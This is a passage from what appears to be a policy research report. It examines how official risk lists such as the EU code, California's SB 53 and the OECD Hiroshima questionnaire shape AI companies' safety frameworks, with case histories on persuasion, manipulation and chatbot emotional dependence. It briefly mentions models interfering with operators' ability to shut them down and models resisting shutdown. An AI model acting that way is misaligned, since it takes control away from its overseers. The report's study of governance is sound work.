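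Companies had their own reasons to keep their lists short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three main areas of risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm is either immediate or irreversible. A slow, reversible harm fails this test however many people it affects. OpenAI adopted the test in April 2025, before the final EU code and SB 53, so neither can be the original reason it excluded such harms.

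### Separate documents for regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have one framework for their own purposes and another for regulators. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach and says that its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. OpenAI says this second document is both the framework that California requires and a public summary of the one that the EU code requires.

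Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the division more directly. The company wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, to mean dangers such as threats to human existence, and leaves California's definition to other documents. It refers readers to Anthropic's usage policy and societal impacts research for non-catastrophic risks.

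This arrangement could protect a company's own priorities from official lists, because staff can fill in the regulator's categories in one document while senior managers keep using different ones for their main decisions. It could also be what Power calls decoupling, where the regulator's document has little effect on the work. One test is whether a bad result on manipulation has ever delayed a release or led to new safeguards. Companies that sign the EU code promise to proceed with a model only if they judge all its systemic risks acceptable, so a serious result should have one of these effects.

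Having two documents also affects which promises the law covers. California requires Anthropic and OpenAI to follow their compliance documents and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to them. The voluntary frameworks may therefore be easier to change, although California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk still applies.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its voluntary policy, along with references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation, but thought Anthropic might have concluded that these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Alternatively, the voluntary policy may no longer have needed to cover them because the compliance framework did.

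Anthropic kept working on cyber after dropping it from the policy. Its July 2026 summary describes Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use an advanced model, Mythos Preview, to find and fix security flaws in important software. Someone who read only the policy's successive versions would have concluded that cyber had become less important to the company.

### The study of 12 frameworks

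Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones. One researcher initially scored the first three subjects and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores.

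Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers acknowledged that their standard was demanding for a young industry.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest for covering known risks, at 63% and 43%. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas that the researchers suggested, but OpenAI divided the risks from autonomous models into more detailed categories. Companies were worse at explaining what they had left out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% on this criterion. Cohere did give a reason for excluding radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models, saying that the research on them was too immature.

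No company scored above 10% for promising to look for unknown risks. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might reveal new ones, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the 12 described a process for finding kinds of harm not already on its list.

Official risk lists probably didn't cause this apparent neglect of unlisted risks, although it is what critics of templates would expect. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework and OpenAI's April 2025 framework, both of which predate the final EU code and SB 53. Companies had therefore organised their frameworks around a few known dangers before any binding law specified which ones to include.

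The result also doesn't show that companies weren't looking, because the researchers counted only commitments in the frameworks themselves. For example, they didn't count the open-ended red teaming that Anthropic described in a 2022 research paper, because they couldn't tell whether the company still did it.

The scores for known risks have the same weakness as the scoring studies of 2023. The four suggested areas closely resemble the EU's four mandatory risks, so a company that copied the EU list would tend to score well whether or not its testing improved. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed SaferAI's role and published their reasons for every score.

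### The duty to look for other risks

Under the EU code, a company looks for risks beyond the named four in three steps:

1. List possible risks of the broad types in the code's appendix. The examples there include harm to public mental health, discrimination, environmental damage, non-human welfare and concentration of power.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk, such as how quickly it could spread and which abilities of the model would contribute to it.
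3. Decide which risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

The last step gives companies a good deal of discretion. A company might accept that its chatbot harms some users' mental health but argue that older and weaker chatbots do too, so the risk is not specific to advanced models. It would then have no duty under this part of the code to consider the risk further.

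A company also has a reason to name only four risks. For each systemic risk it identifies, it must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model after release. It usually must also bring in independent evaluators. The code suggests giving the testing team at least 20 business days for most risks. In the multitask model, naming a fifth risk adds to the company's listed work without necessarily earning it more credit from the regulator.

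For each of the four compulsory risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on the model's abilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This slightly easier rule could make companies more willing to name harms that are hard to measure, but it could also leave those harms with weaker safeguards.

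Other parts of the code could bring neglected risks to a company's attention. Signatories must report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. When they list possible risks, they must consider such incidents and any risks that the AI Office tells them about. Their tests must include some open-ended exploration, though only of risks they have already identified.

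Public documents contain little evidence about whether companies have used their duty to look for risks beyond the EU's four. The short descriptions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance frameworks name only those four, but the descriptions may be incomplete, and OpenAI introduces its list with "including". The reports on individual models should contain more evidence, because they must explain how the company looked for other risks. The code requires companies to give these reports to the AI Office, but not to publish them in full.

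METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which companies can adapt, always selects the EU's four risks, in wording close to the code's, and then provides criteria for choosing others. A company that adopted it would also say in its model cards which risks it had considered and why it had included or excluded each one. Outsiders could then see whether the company had seriously considered a fifth risk or had copied the code's examples and dismissed them in a sentence.

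California has no equivalent duty. SB 53 requires an annual review of the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but not of the definition of catastrophic risk. A newly discovered kind of harm could therefore stay outside the law until legislators amended it.

### Federal access before release

The US government may also be influencing what companies test, even without a published list. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose its details.

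A company that knew which abilities the government would examine would have a strong reason to test for them first, because a bad result could delay a profitable product. This might affect its priorities more than a public questionnaire would. But the terms of the testing are unpublished, so outsiders can't compare them with companies' frameworks or find out which risks the terms leave out. The testing also makes any framework revised after June 2026 harder to interpret, because a change that seems to follow the EU code or SB 53 may be a response to federal testers.

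### The limits of a before-and-after comparison

Six companies are too few to estimate a template's effect reliably. Adding the rest of the industry would not help much, since the chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed that its systemic-risk requirements would apply to only about five to 15 developers.

There is no good comparison group either. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU code, and its framework from that month named neither manipulation nor loss of control. But Meta is still subject to the AI Act and SB 53. Chinese developers follow a different official list, and most had not published frameworks.

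Some of the "before" versions may already reflect the EU code, because companies could read its drafts. METR had based a version of its example framework on the third draft.

Meanwhile, the models and the competition between their developers changed. A company might add a risk because a new model could cause it. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. It dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, arguing that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 had called for that change.

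Comparing work on different risks within the same company would give stronger evidence. The EU code requires companies to address manipulation risks, California's law does not, and neither requires them to address discrimination. If safety work were increasing only because teams were growing, work on both risks should increase. If work on manipulation rose sharply after the EU code while work on discrimination stayed level, the code would be a more plausible cause, although researchers would still have to check whether models had become much more persuasive in the same period. If work on discrimination fell, that would suggest the required work was displacing it. Researchers could run this test only with internal records that companies don't have to publish.

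## Case histories: manipulation and emotional dependence on chatbots

When a company revises its whole framework at once, it is hard to tell why it added or removed any one risk. Tracing a single risk by date makes it easier to rule out some explanations. OpenAI listed persuasion before the EU did and then removed it, while Google DeepMind added manipulation after the EU had named it. Emotional dependence, in which people rely on a chatbot for company or comfort in ways that harm them, was not on the main official lists when companies began to study it.

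### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. No draft of the EU code existed yet. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a second version that dropped persuasion from the list.

OpenAI measures tracked abilities for each major release, and it must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them. These steps no longer apply to persuasion. OpenAI also left persuasion out of a new second tier, called research categories, for abilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously.

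OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The framework covers only severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI didn't explain why persuasion failed to meet the criteria. One likely difficulty is that a model that slightly shifts many people's opinions may do harm that nobody can date or measure in dollars.

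OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said the company would handle them through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures control how people use a model and don't require OpenAI to test how persuasive a new one is. But OpenAI said it was still studying persuasion, so the change isn't evidence that the research stopped. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue.

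Officials in Brussels were moving in the opposite direction. The first draft of the EU code, in November 2024, included persuasion and manipulation among its systemic risks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). It also included large-scale discrimination, which is not one of the four named risks in the final code. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced the third draft on 11 March 2025. That draft required developers to assess "harmful manipulation". Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, criticised the requirement in its comments, *EU AI Act*.

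OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework five weeks after a draft that would have required companies to assess it. OpenAI wrote in the same framework that "relevant legal and policy mandates" could inform its choice of risks, so it had a way to take the draft into account. However, it credited Meta's framework with partly inspiring its new criteria. OpenAI may have expected to address manipulation in a separate document for regulators, as it later did.

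| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI tracks persuasion |
| November 2024 | The first draft of the EU code lists persuasion and manipulation |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind updates its framework without adding manipulation |
| 11 March 2025 | The third EU draft requires companies to assess harmful manipulation |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the final code |
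| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a manipulation threshold |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind keeps the threshold in its next version |

### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

The new threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. The company called the threshold exploratory and warned that it might change substantially. It recommended fairly light protection against theft of these models' weights, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI, by contrast, doesn't track slow harms unless they are irreversible.

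Google DeepMind did not mention the EU code in the framework or the announcement. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the addition built on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. That research began well before the code, since the company described work on persuasion to the British government in 2023.

The wording nonetheless suggests that the code influenced the revision. The European Commission's code requires companies to reassess a framework when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that it is no longer adequate. Google DeepMind promised to update its framework if it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy had been "materially undermined". That passage uses the AI Act's term, "systemic risk", although the company otherwise writes about "severe" risks. The code also describes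 people losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, and Flynn and colleagues described models that interfere with operators' ability to do the same three things.

Someone revising the framework was therefore probably working with the code or one of its drafts. The shared phrases are about updates and loss of control, though, and the definition of manipulation is the company's own. The code may have turned existing research into a formal threshold, but it can't have started the research.

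Google DeepMind also appears to have done some work under the new heading. A company representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that it had developed new manipulation tests, some involving human participants. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described an experiment meant to measure both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to use no AI, a model with explicit steering, or a model without it. They then measured attitudes and behaviour again.

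A study like this takes far more work than adding a paragraph to a policy, so it is better evidence than the threshold that the company is working on a risk the code lists. It doesn't show that the code led the company to do more of that work. Google DeepMind had developed its new tests by September 2025, ten weeks after the final code was published, and may have started on them before the drafts came out.

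The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added lower thresholds to catch significant risks before they become severe. These thresholds cover CBRN threats and the risks from AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation, although the company said it might add more. The EU names both CBRN threats and manipulation as risks, so official lists alone do not easily explain why the framework treats them so differently.

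### Dependence before anyone listed it

None of the nine headings in the UK's 2023 request concerned emotional dependence, nor did any of the areas the White House named for red teaming. A company could have discussed it under a general heading such as research on societal risks. Google DeepMind came close to this when it told the British government about its work on people treating AI systems as human.

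OpenAI also raised the subject early, in its August 2024 report on GPT-4o. The report had a section on emotional reliance, prompted partly by testers who spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. In April 2025, in the paragraph that explained the removal of persuasion, OpenAI wrote that it continued to study its models' "relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. So it was doing at least some work on a risk that neither its own framework nor the main official lists named.

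The later lists still mostly leave out emotional dependence. The EU code's definition of harmful manipulation requires "strategic distortion", and dependence doesn't fit because a lonely person can become attached to a chatbot without anyone planning it. Dependence also falls outside California's and New York's definition of catastrophic risk.

### Lawsuits, federal orders and a state law

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, alleging that her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to one of its characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his dependence on it and helped him plan his suicide. The complaints don't establish what caused either death. Researchers had already described this kind of harm in general terms, and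 the lawsuits brought it to courts and newspapers with named victims.

In early September, Meta and OpenAI announced new restrictions on what their chatbots could say about suicide, according to Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry*. A week later, on 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Insurance Journal's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) described the orders as part of growing scrutiny of chatbot developers.

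The FTC (2025) asked the companies how they measured, tested and monitored harm to children and teenagers before and after release. It used its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The orders are also a reporting template, but they cover subjects that the frontier safety templates leave out. Companies have to explain how they make money from users' engagement and how they develop and approve characters. According to Stocktwits, the commission also asked how much time people spent with companion chatbots, how common sexual exchanges with minors were and whether parents used the available controls.

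These questions address the business reasons a company might have for encouraging attachment. If a product earns more the longer people talk to it, a safety team trying to reduce dependence may be working against the growth team. A template limited to model testing could fail to reveal that conflict. However, the commission concentrated on children and teenagers, so a company could answer in detail and say little about dependent adults.

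California then passed SB 243, a law specifically about companion chatbots. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a child, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

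Operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The law as signed doesn't require them to report any measure of dependence. This could produce a smaller version of the problem that critics see in the frontier lists. Companies might improve how they detect suicidal messages because the state counts referrals, but do less about the months of growing isolation that may come first. The break reminders are one of the few parts of the law that apply to that earlier stage.

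On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. It estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is a small share of a very large number of people, and the estimate depends on how OpenAI defined and detected attachment. The company committed to testing routinely for emotional reliance even though neither the EU code nor SB 53 named that risk.

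### Which explanations fit the dates

The dates rule out some explanations for each change, but fewer than it might seem, because companies can act in anticipation of a law or an order.

| Change | Explanations that don't fit the dates | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | Copying the EU's list, which already included manipulation | Its own criteria; Meta's example; a wish to test for fewer risks |
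| Google DeepMind adds manipulation, September 2025 | Matching OpenAI's current framework; penalties already imposed under the AI Act | The EU code; its own research; press attention |
| OpenAI discusses emotional reliance, August 2024 | Both lawsuits, the federal orders and California's companion law | Researchers' concern; observations of testers; press attention |
| Meta and OpenAI restrict conversations about suicide, September 2025 | Receipt of the federal orders | Lawsuits; press attention; user data; advance word of the orders |
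| OpenAI adds emotional reliance to its standard tests, October 2025 | None of the main rivals | Lawsuits; the federal orders; state law; press attention; user data; researchers' concern |

The last change is the hardest to explain because the Raine lawsuit, the federal orders and the signing of SB 243 all came in the two months before it, between late August and mid-October. The effects of litigation and press attention are especially hard to separate, since a lawsuit generates news coverage, which may lead more families to contact a lawyer. OpenAI's researchers could also have spent those months finishing a test they had planned since 2024.

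Researchers' own concern more plausibly explains why the work began than why OpenAI made the test standard, more than a year after it first wrote about emotional reliance. Researchers may have needed that time to build a reliable test, or managers may have acted only when the risk became expensive. Records of whether the test was still unfinished before August 2025, or was finished and awaiting approval, would help distinguish the two explanations.

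Another comparison is with chatbot companies that were not among the seven that received the federal orders, such as Anthropic and Microsoft. If they introduced similar tests at about the same time, that would suggest that the orders mattered less and shared causes, such as news coverage, mattered more. The comparison would be imperfect because the commission chose companies whose products it thought children were using as companions, and those companies had more reason to act even without the orders.

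### Two prominent cases

OpenAI studied emotional dependence without being told to, which contradicts the strongest version of the narrowing claim, that companies ignore any risk officials leave off their lists. The history of persuasion also shows that a company can reduce its commitments on a risk while officials are adding that risk to their lists.

Neither case can show how often unlisted risks get attention. Both are well documented because they became prominent, and a risk that every company neglected would have left no framework revisions or test announcements. Suppose there were 20 serious unlisted risks and companies worked on only two of them. A researcher who studied only those two would find the same encouraging record as if companies had worked on all 20.

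Dependence also differed from many harms because families could identify who had been hurt, name the product and take the company to court. If chatbots gradually made people worse at reasoning for themselves, no individual would have an obvious claim, and journalists would have less of a story. Litigation and publicity might therefore make up for gaps in official lists only where the harm has recognisable victims. Companies' own procedures offer little reassurance about other harms, because Stelling and colleagues found little in them about looking for unknown risks.

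A fairer test would choose the risks before anyone knew whether companies had acted on them. Researchers could take a broad catalogue from 2024, such as the 314 risks in the comparison of government and company policies, draw 30 at random and look for the tests, safeguards and staff that companies have since assigned to each. They would need access to internal records, because otherwise they would again count only the work companies chose to publish.

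## Interviews and surveys: what happens inside companies that fill in the forms

AI companies rarely show outsiders how their safety teams spend their time, but the people who fill in official forms have been more willing to talk. Researchers in Tokyo and Washington have questioned the first users of the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework, and the OECD itself has analysed the answers.

### The questions

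The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. Risk identification and evaluation (eight questions)
2. Risk management and information security (eight)
3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems (five)
4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency (eight)
5. Content authentication, such as watermarks (two)
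6. Research and investment in AI safety and societal risks (four)
7. Human and global interests (four)

Some questions are open, such as "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" But 14 of the 39 begin with "Does your organization", and a company could answer another four with a yes or no before adding any detail. The form mentions harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, but not biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

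Companies must answer every question and report again each year, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Officials check that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they don't verify the substance of the answers. They can remove a company from the website if they find it gave false information. Otherwise, a company that answers each question with one vague sentence gets the same listing as one that answers in detail, so the form itself gives companies little reason to do more safety work.

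### Who writes the answers

*Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) advises companies to appoint a coordinator to collect existing policies and public documents, ask each department to fill the gaps and get senior managers to approve the result. Six companies describe their experience in the handbook. Microsoft's legal, technical and policy teams worked from documents the company already had, including its frontier safety framework, and went through several drafts.

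The Japanese telecoms company KDDI gave the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. Staff then checked the answers and executives approved them. Writing a report this way probably takes little time from safety work, but is unlikely to uncover anything the company didn't already know.

The handbook comes with a worksheet of sample answers, which Ema and colleagues adapted from reports that companies filed in April 2025. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has also published a question-by-question guide. If later reports resemble the early ones, the companies may have adopted similar practices, or their staff may just have used the same sample answers.

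The handbook advises companies that have nothing in place to say so rather than leave a question blank, and ideally to give a timeline, such as promising a policy within the next financial year. This advice could affect the work itself, because a public promise gives staff a deadline and something to show managers when they ask for money. Researchers could check the following year whether the company had kept its promise, but only if they had saved the first report. When Ema and colleagues wrote the handbook, the OECD's website no longer showed earlier versions of a report once a company had updated it.

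### Interviews with the people who drafted the reports

In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Seven were Japanese companies, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. They spent 30 to 45 minutes with each company, mostly talking to the people who had drafted its answers. They had also contacted the other eight organisations, including Anthropic, but had not interviewed them by late June.

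Some interviewees had mainly rearranged public information to fill in the form, while others had to collect new data inside the company and prepare extra documents. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to other departments and coordinate their answers.

Many interviewees nonetheless thought this coordination was useful, because departments had to agree on what the company did and who was responsible for it. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises Perset and Fialho Esposito's analysis of 20 reports, also says that several participants found the exercise had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. The two studies covered many of the same companies, so they are not fully independent.

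An insurer's experience makes the benefit more believable. Phil Dawson's firm, Armilla AI, insures and evaluates AI systems. At the event recorded in Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that two or three years earlier, larger companies had sometimes struggled to give the firm the information it needed because nobody had gathered it in one place. This had improved as the market matured, which suggests that companies also had commercial reasons to get organised.

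Better coordination could make products safer if, for example, executives learned about a worrying test result sooner, or it could just make a company's documents more consistent. SoftBank claimed more than most companies in the handbook, crediting its participation with better AI ethics education and refined rules for using generative AI. The questionnaire covers staff training, so this may be a case where a company did more of something because the template included it. But the evidence is a short statement from SoftBank itself, in a guide meant to help others take part.

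Many interviewees found some questions unclear. They didn't know whether to describe a particular model or the whole company, or how much detail to give. Participants in the 2024 pilot had already asked for clearer instructions and fewer repetitive questions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. Some interviewees thought the vagueness was useful because it let very different organisations take part.

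In June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking of companies to a meeting of interviewees, officials and academics in Tokyo, and some participants objected strongly. The researchers warned that crude rankings could lead companies to concentrate on their scores, as Espeland and Sauder found American law schools had done. Companies also have a more self-serving reason to dislike rankings, which could expose weak safety practices. The objections suggest that companies would care about their scores, but they don't show whether companies would respond by improving their safety work or just by getting better at filling in the forms.

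### What the reports contained

Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, published a broader study in January 2026. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed designers of the framework, companies that might use it, and civil society groups.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and their length is a poor guide to how much safety work a company does. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28 and Anthropic's at 10. A Korean preparatory school filed 14 pages. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed 43 pages even though it marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

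About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. Large companies did this most, and some foundation model developers gave short answers that referred readers to their published policies. Bogen and colleagues concluded that companies facing the most public scrutiny may give less detail than they could. A researcher who counted topics in the reports alone would therefore underestimate what these companies had written about safety, and would have even weaker evidence of what they had done.

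Even the longer answers were mostly general. Organisations described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the wording of the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer by confirming that it has a policy. On privacy, for example, companies said they had policies and practices but revealed little about how they removed personal details from training data.

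However, wording can't be the whole explanation. One question is whether a company discloses its privacy policies, but another is how it protects privacy and stops its systems from revealing sensitive data. The second question clearly calls for a description of methods, but companies mostly didn't give one. They may have wanted to protect trade secrets or avoid statements that a lawyer could use against them.

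The form's wording probably does more to explain the lack of numbers. The only question that mentions quantitative measures asks whether a company uses them to evaluate risk and "with what caveats". It doesn't ask for the results, so a company could answer it fully without giving any figures.

The survey is weaker evidence than the reading of the reports. Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. The survey is therefore better evidence of how outsiders see the form than of what happens inside companies.

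Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund Brookings without restrictions on how it uses the money, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the study's praise for the framework, but probably not about its complaint that companies' answers were vague.

### Different answers to the same question

The form's first question is how a company defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". KDDI replied in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it sorts risks by use case, based on its own AI principles and taking account of official documents, including Japan's business guidelines, the EU's AI Act and an American risk management framework. Because KDDI drew on several official documents, any later change in its categories would be harder to trace to a single template.

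Developers of highly capable models instead used the same section to describe thresholds at which a model's abilities trigger extra safeguards, according to the OECD. Larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society, while other organisations looked at particular applications. Bogen and colleagues found that Data Privacy and AI, a small German consultancy, used its report to explain how it advises clients.

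These differences make sense, since a telecoms company that uses AI in customer service faces different dangers from a company that trains frontier models. But they also show that a shared heading does little to make companies discuss the same harms. MLex reported that Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI developer Cohere, welcomed the OECD's attempt to standardise questions. She was speaking about companies' responses to the Seoul commitments, in which Cohere had concentrated on privacy, security and languages while others focused on what she called "more sci fi, long-term risks". Asking every company how it classifies risk would not resolve that disagreement.

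The OECD's analysis also describes investment in AI safety as growing. A single round of reports is poor evidence of a trend unless companies give comparable figures for earlier years. Bogen and colleagues found few figures of any kind.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven sections but replaces many open questions with checkboxes. It has 31 numbered questions instead of 39, though many have several follow-ups. The table shows the changes most likely to affect what companies write.

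| Subject | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | How the company defines "unreasonable risks", with no examples | A box for capability thresholds, with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy as examples; a required answer on how the company sets thresholds |
| Finding risks | An open question about the company's practices | A list of 17 practices, plus "other" |
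| AI agents, which can plan and act by themselves | No separate question | A question on controls such as human approval and activity logs |
| Safety research | Topics include bias, disinformation and fairness | Topics include "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity" instead |
| Society and the environment | Research to reduce "risks" | Research on "considerations" |
| Cost of reporting | No question | An optional estimate of staff time and expenses |

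The OECD (2026) wanted the new version to be easier for small and medium-sized firms. Companies had asked for separate questions for different roles, and Microsoft had proposed the three-way division that the OECD adopted.

The ticked boxes will be easier to compare than essays, but they won't necessarily contain more information. A company can tick "internal red teaming" whether it employs a permanent team or ran one exercise two years ago. Many questions also have a space for tools and metrics, but companies can name them without giving results. Bogen and colleagues had suggested asking whether safety teams were independent of product teams, but the new form has no such question. It does include a question about who decides whether to release a model and what evidence they need, which should be harder to answer with a general statement.

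The new examples of severe risks bring the questionnaire closer to the lists in the EU code and California's SB 53. If application developers start to mention CBRN weapons for the first time, the questionnaire is a likely cause, particularly if their products have nothing to do with chemistry or biology. The same change among frontier developers would be little evidence of the questionnaire's influence, because most already had thresholds for these risks.

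A more interesting test is possible because the OECD removed "bias" and "disinformation" from the list of research topics, although fairness still appears elsewhere in the form. If a company described its research on bias in 2025 but left it out in 2026, researchers could check whether it was still publishing papers on bias and employing the same people. If it was, the template had changed only the report. If the research had shrunk too, but not at similar companies that never filed, the template might have affected the research itself.

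The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be in its next review to submit by 1 September 2026. Many of them will be newcomers, so researchers would learn most by comparing answers from companies that completed both versions of the form.

### Work that the reporting displaced

Neither study of participants was designed to detect whether reporting crowded out other safety work. The sample questions that Ema and colleagues published cover the framework's benefits, possible improvements, intended readers, incentives and the support companies needed. They don't cover what staff would otherwise have done with the time they spent on reporting, or whether any safety project lost staff or funding.

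Bogen and colleagues came a little closer by asking people whose organisations had filed a report whether doing so had helped to "incentivize internal changes" to policies. Respondents could answer yes, maybe or no, but the published study doesn't give the number who chose each answer. A yes could mean anything from a new testing programme to a rewritten paragraph, and the survey had no matching question about work the company had delayed or dropped.

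The findings also depend on who was interviewed. A policy manager who drafts the answers will notice that lawyers and engineers have started talking to each other, but may never hear that a researcher postponed a study of emotional dependence to help with an evaluation. Participating companies had also volunteered to report, often to impress clients or officials, and those that thought the exercise a waste of time were less likely to file. Participants' accounts are reasonable evidence that reporting changes documents and improves coordination, but much weaker evidence that it changes safety work, for better or worse.

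The time spent on the form is probably a smaller danger than the possibility that managers will start to fund the activities on it instead of others. A large company can spare a few people for several weeks, and KDDI's method takes even less staff time. The optional cost question in version 2.0 won't detect this crowding out, because it covers only time and money spent on "compliance activities". Interviewers would learn more by asking safety researchers which projects they had started, postponed or abandoned over the previous two years, and raising the questionnaire only at the end.

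## Natural experiments: what disclosure rules did to unreported pollution and care

The people who fill in AI reporting forms can rarely say what other safety work the reporting displaced. Power plants and nursing homes are easier to study because American officials collect emissions data even from plants that a disclosure rule exempts, and inspectors check aspects of nursing care that public report cards leave out. Economists have used these records to see what happened to unreported pollution and care after the government began publishing data on the rest.

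### How difference-in-differences works

Comparing power plants before and after a disclosure rule would be misleading, because many were changing anyway. Natural gas, for example, became cheap compared with coal, which is dirtier. Difference-in-differences uses plants outside the rule to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose that two groups of plants have these average emission rates, in pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity:

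| Plants | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 2,000 | 1,800 | -10% |
| Exempt | 2,400 | 2,328 | -3% |

If the reporting plants had followed the same trend as the exempt ones, their rates would have fallen by 3% without the rule. The researcher therefore credits the rule with the remaining seven percentage points of the drop. The method compares only the changes, so it doesn't matter that the exempt plants were dirtier to begin with.

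The method assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same pace without the rule. Researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years, though this check can't rule out a later shock that affected only one of them.

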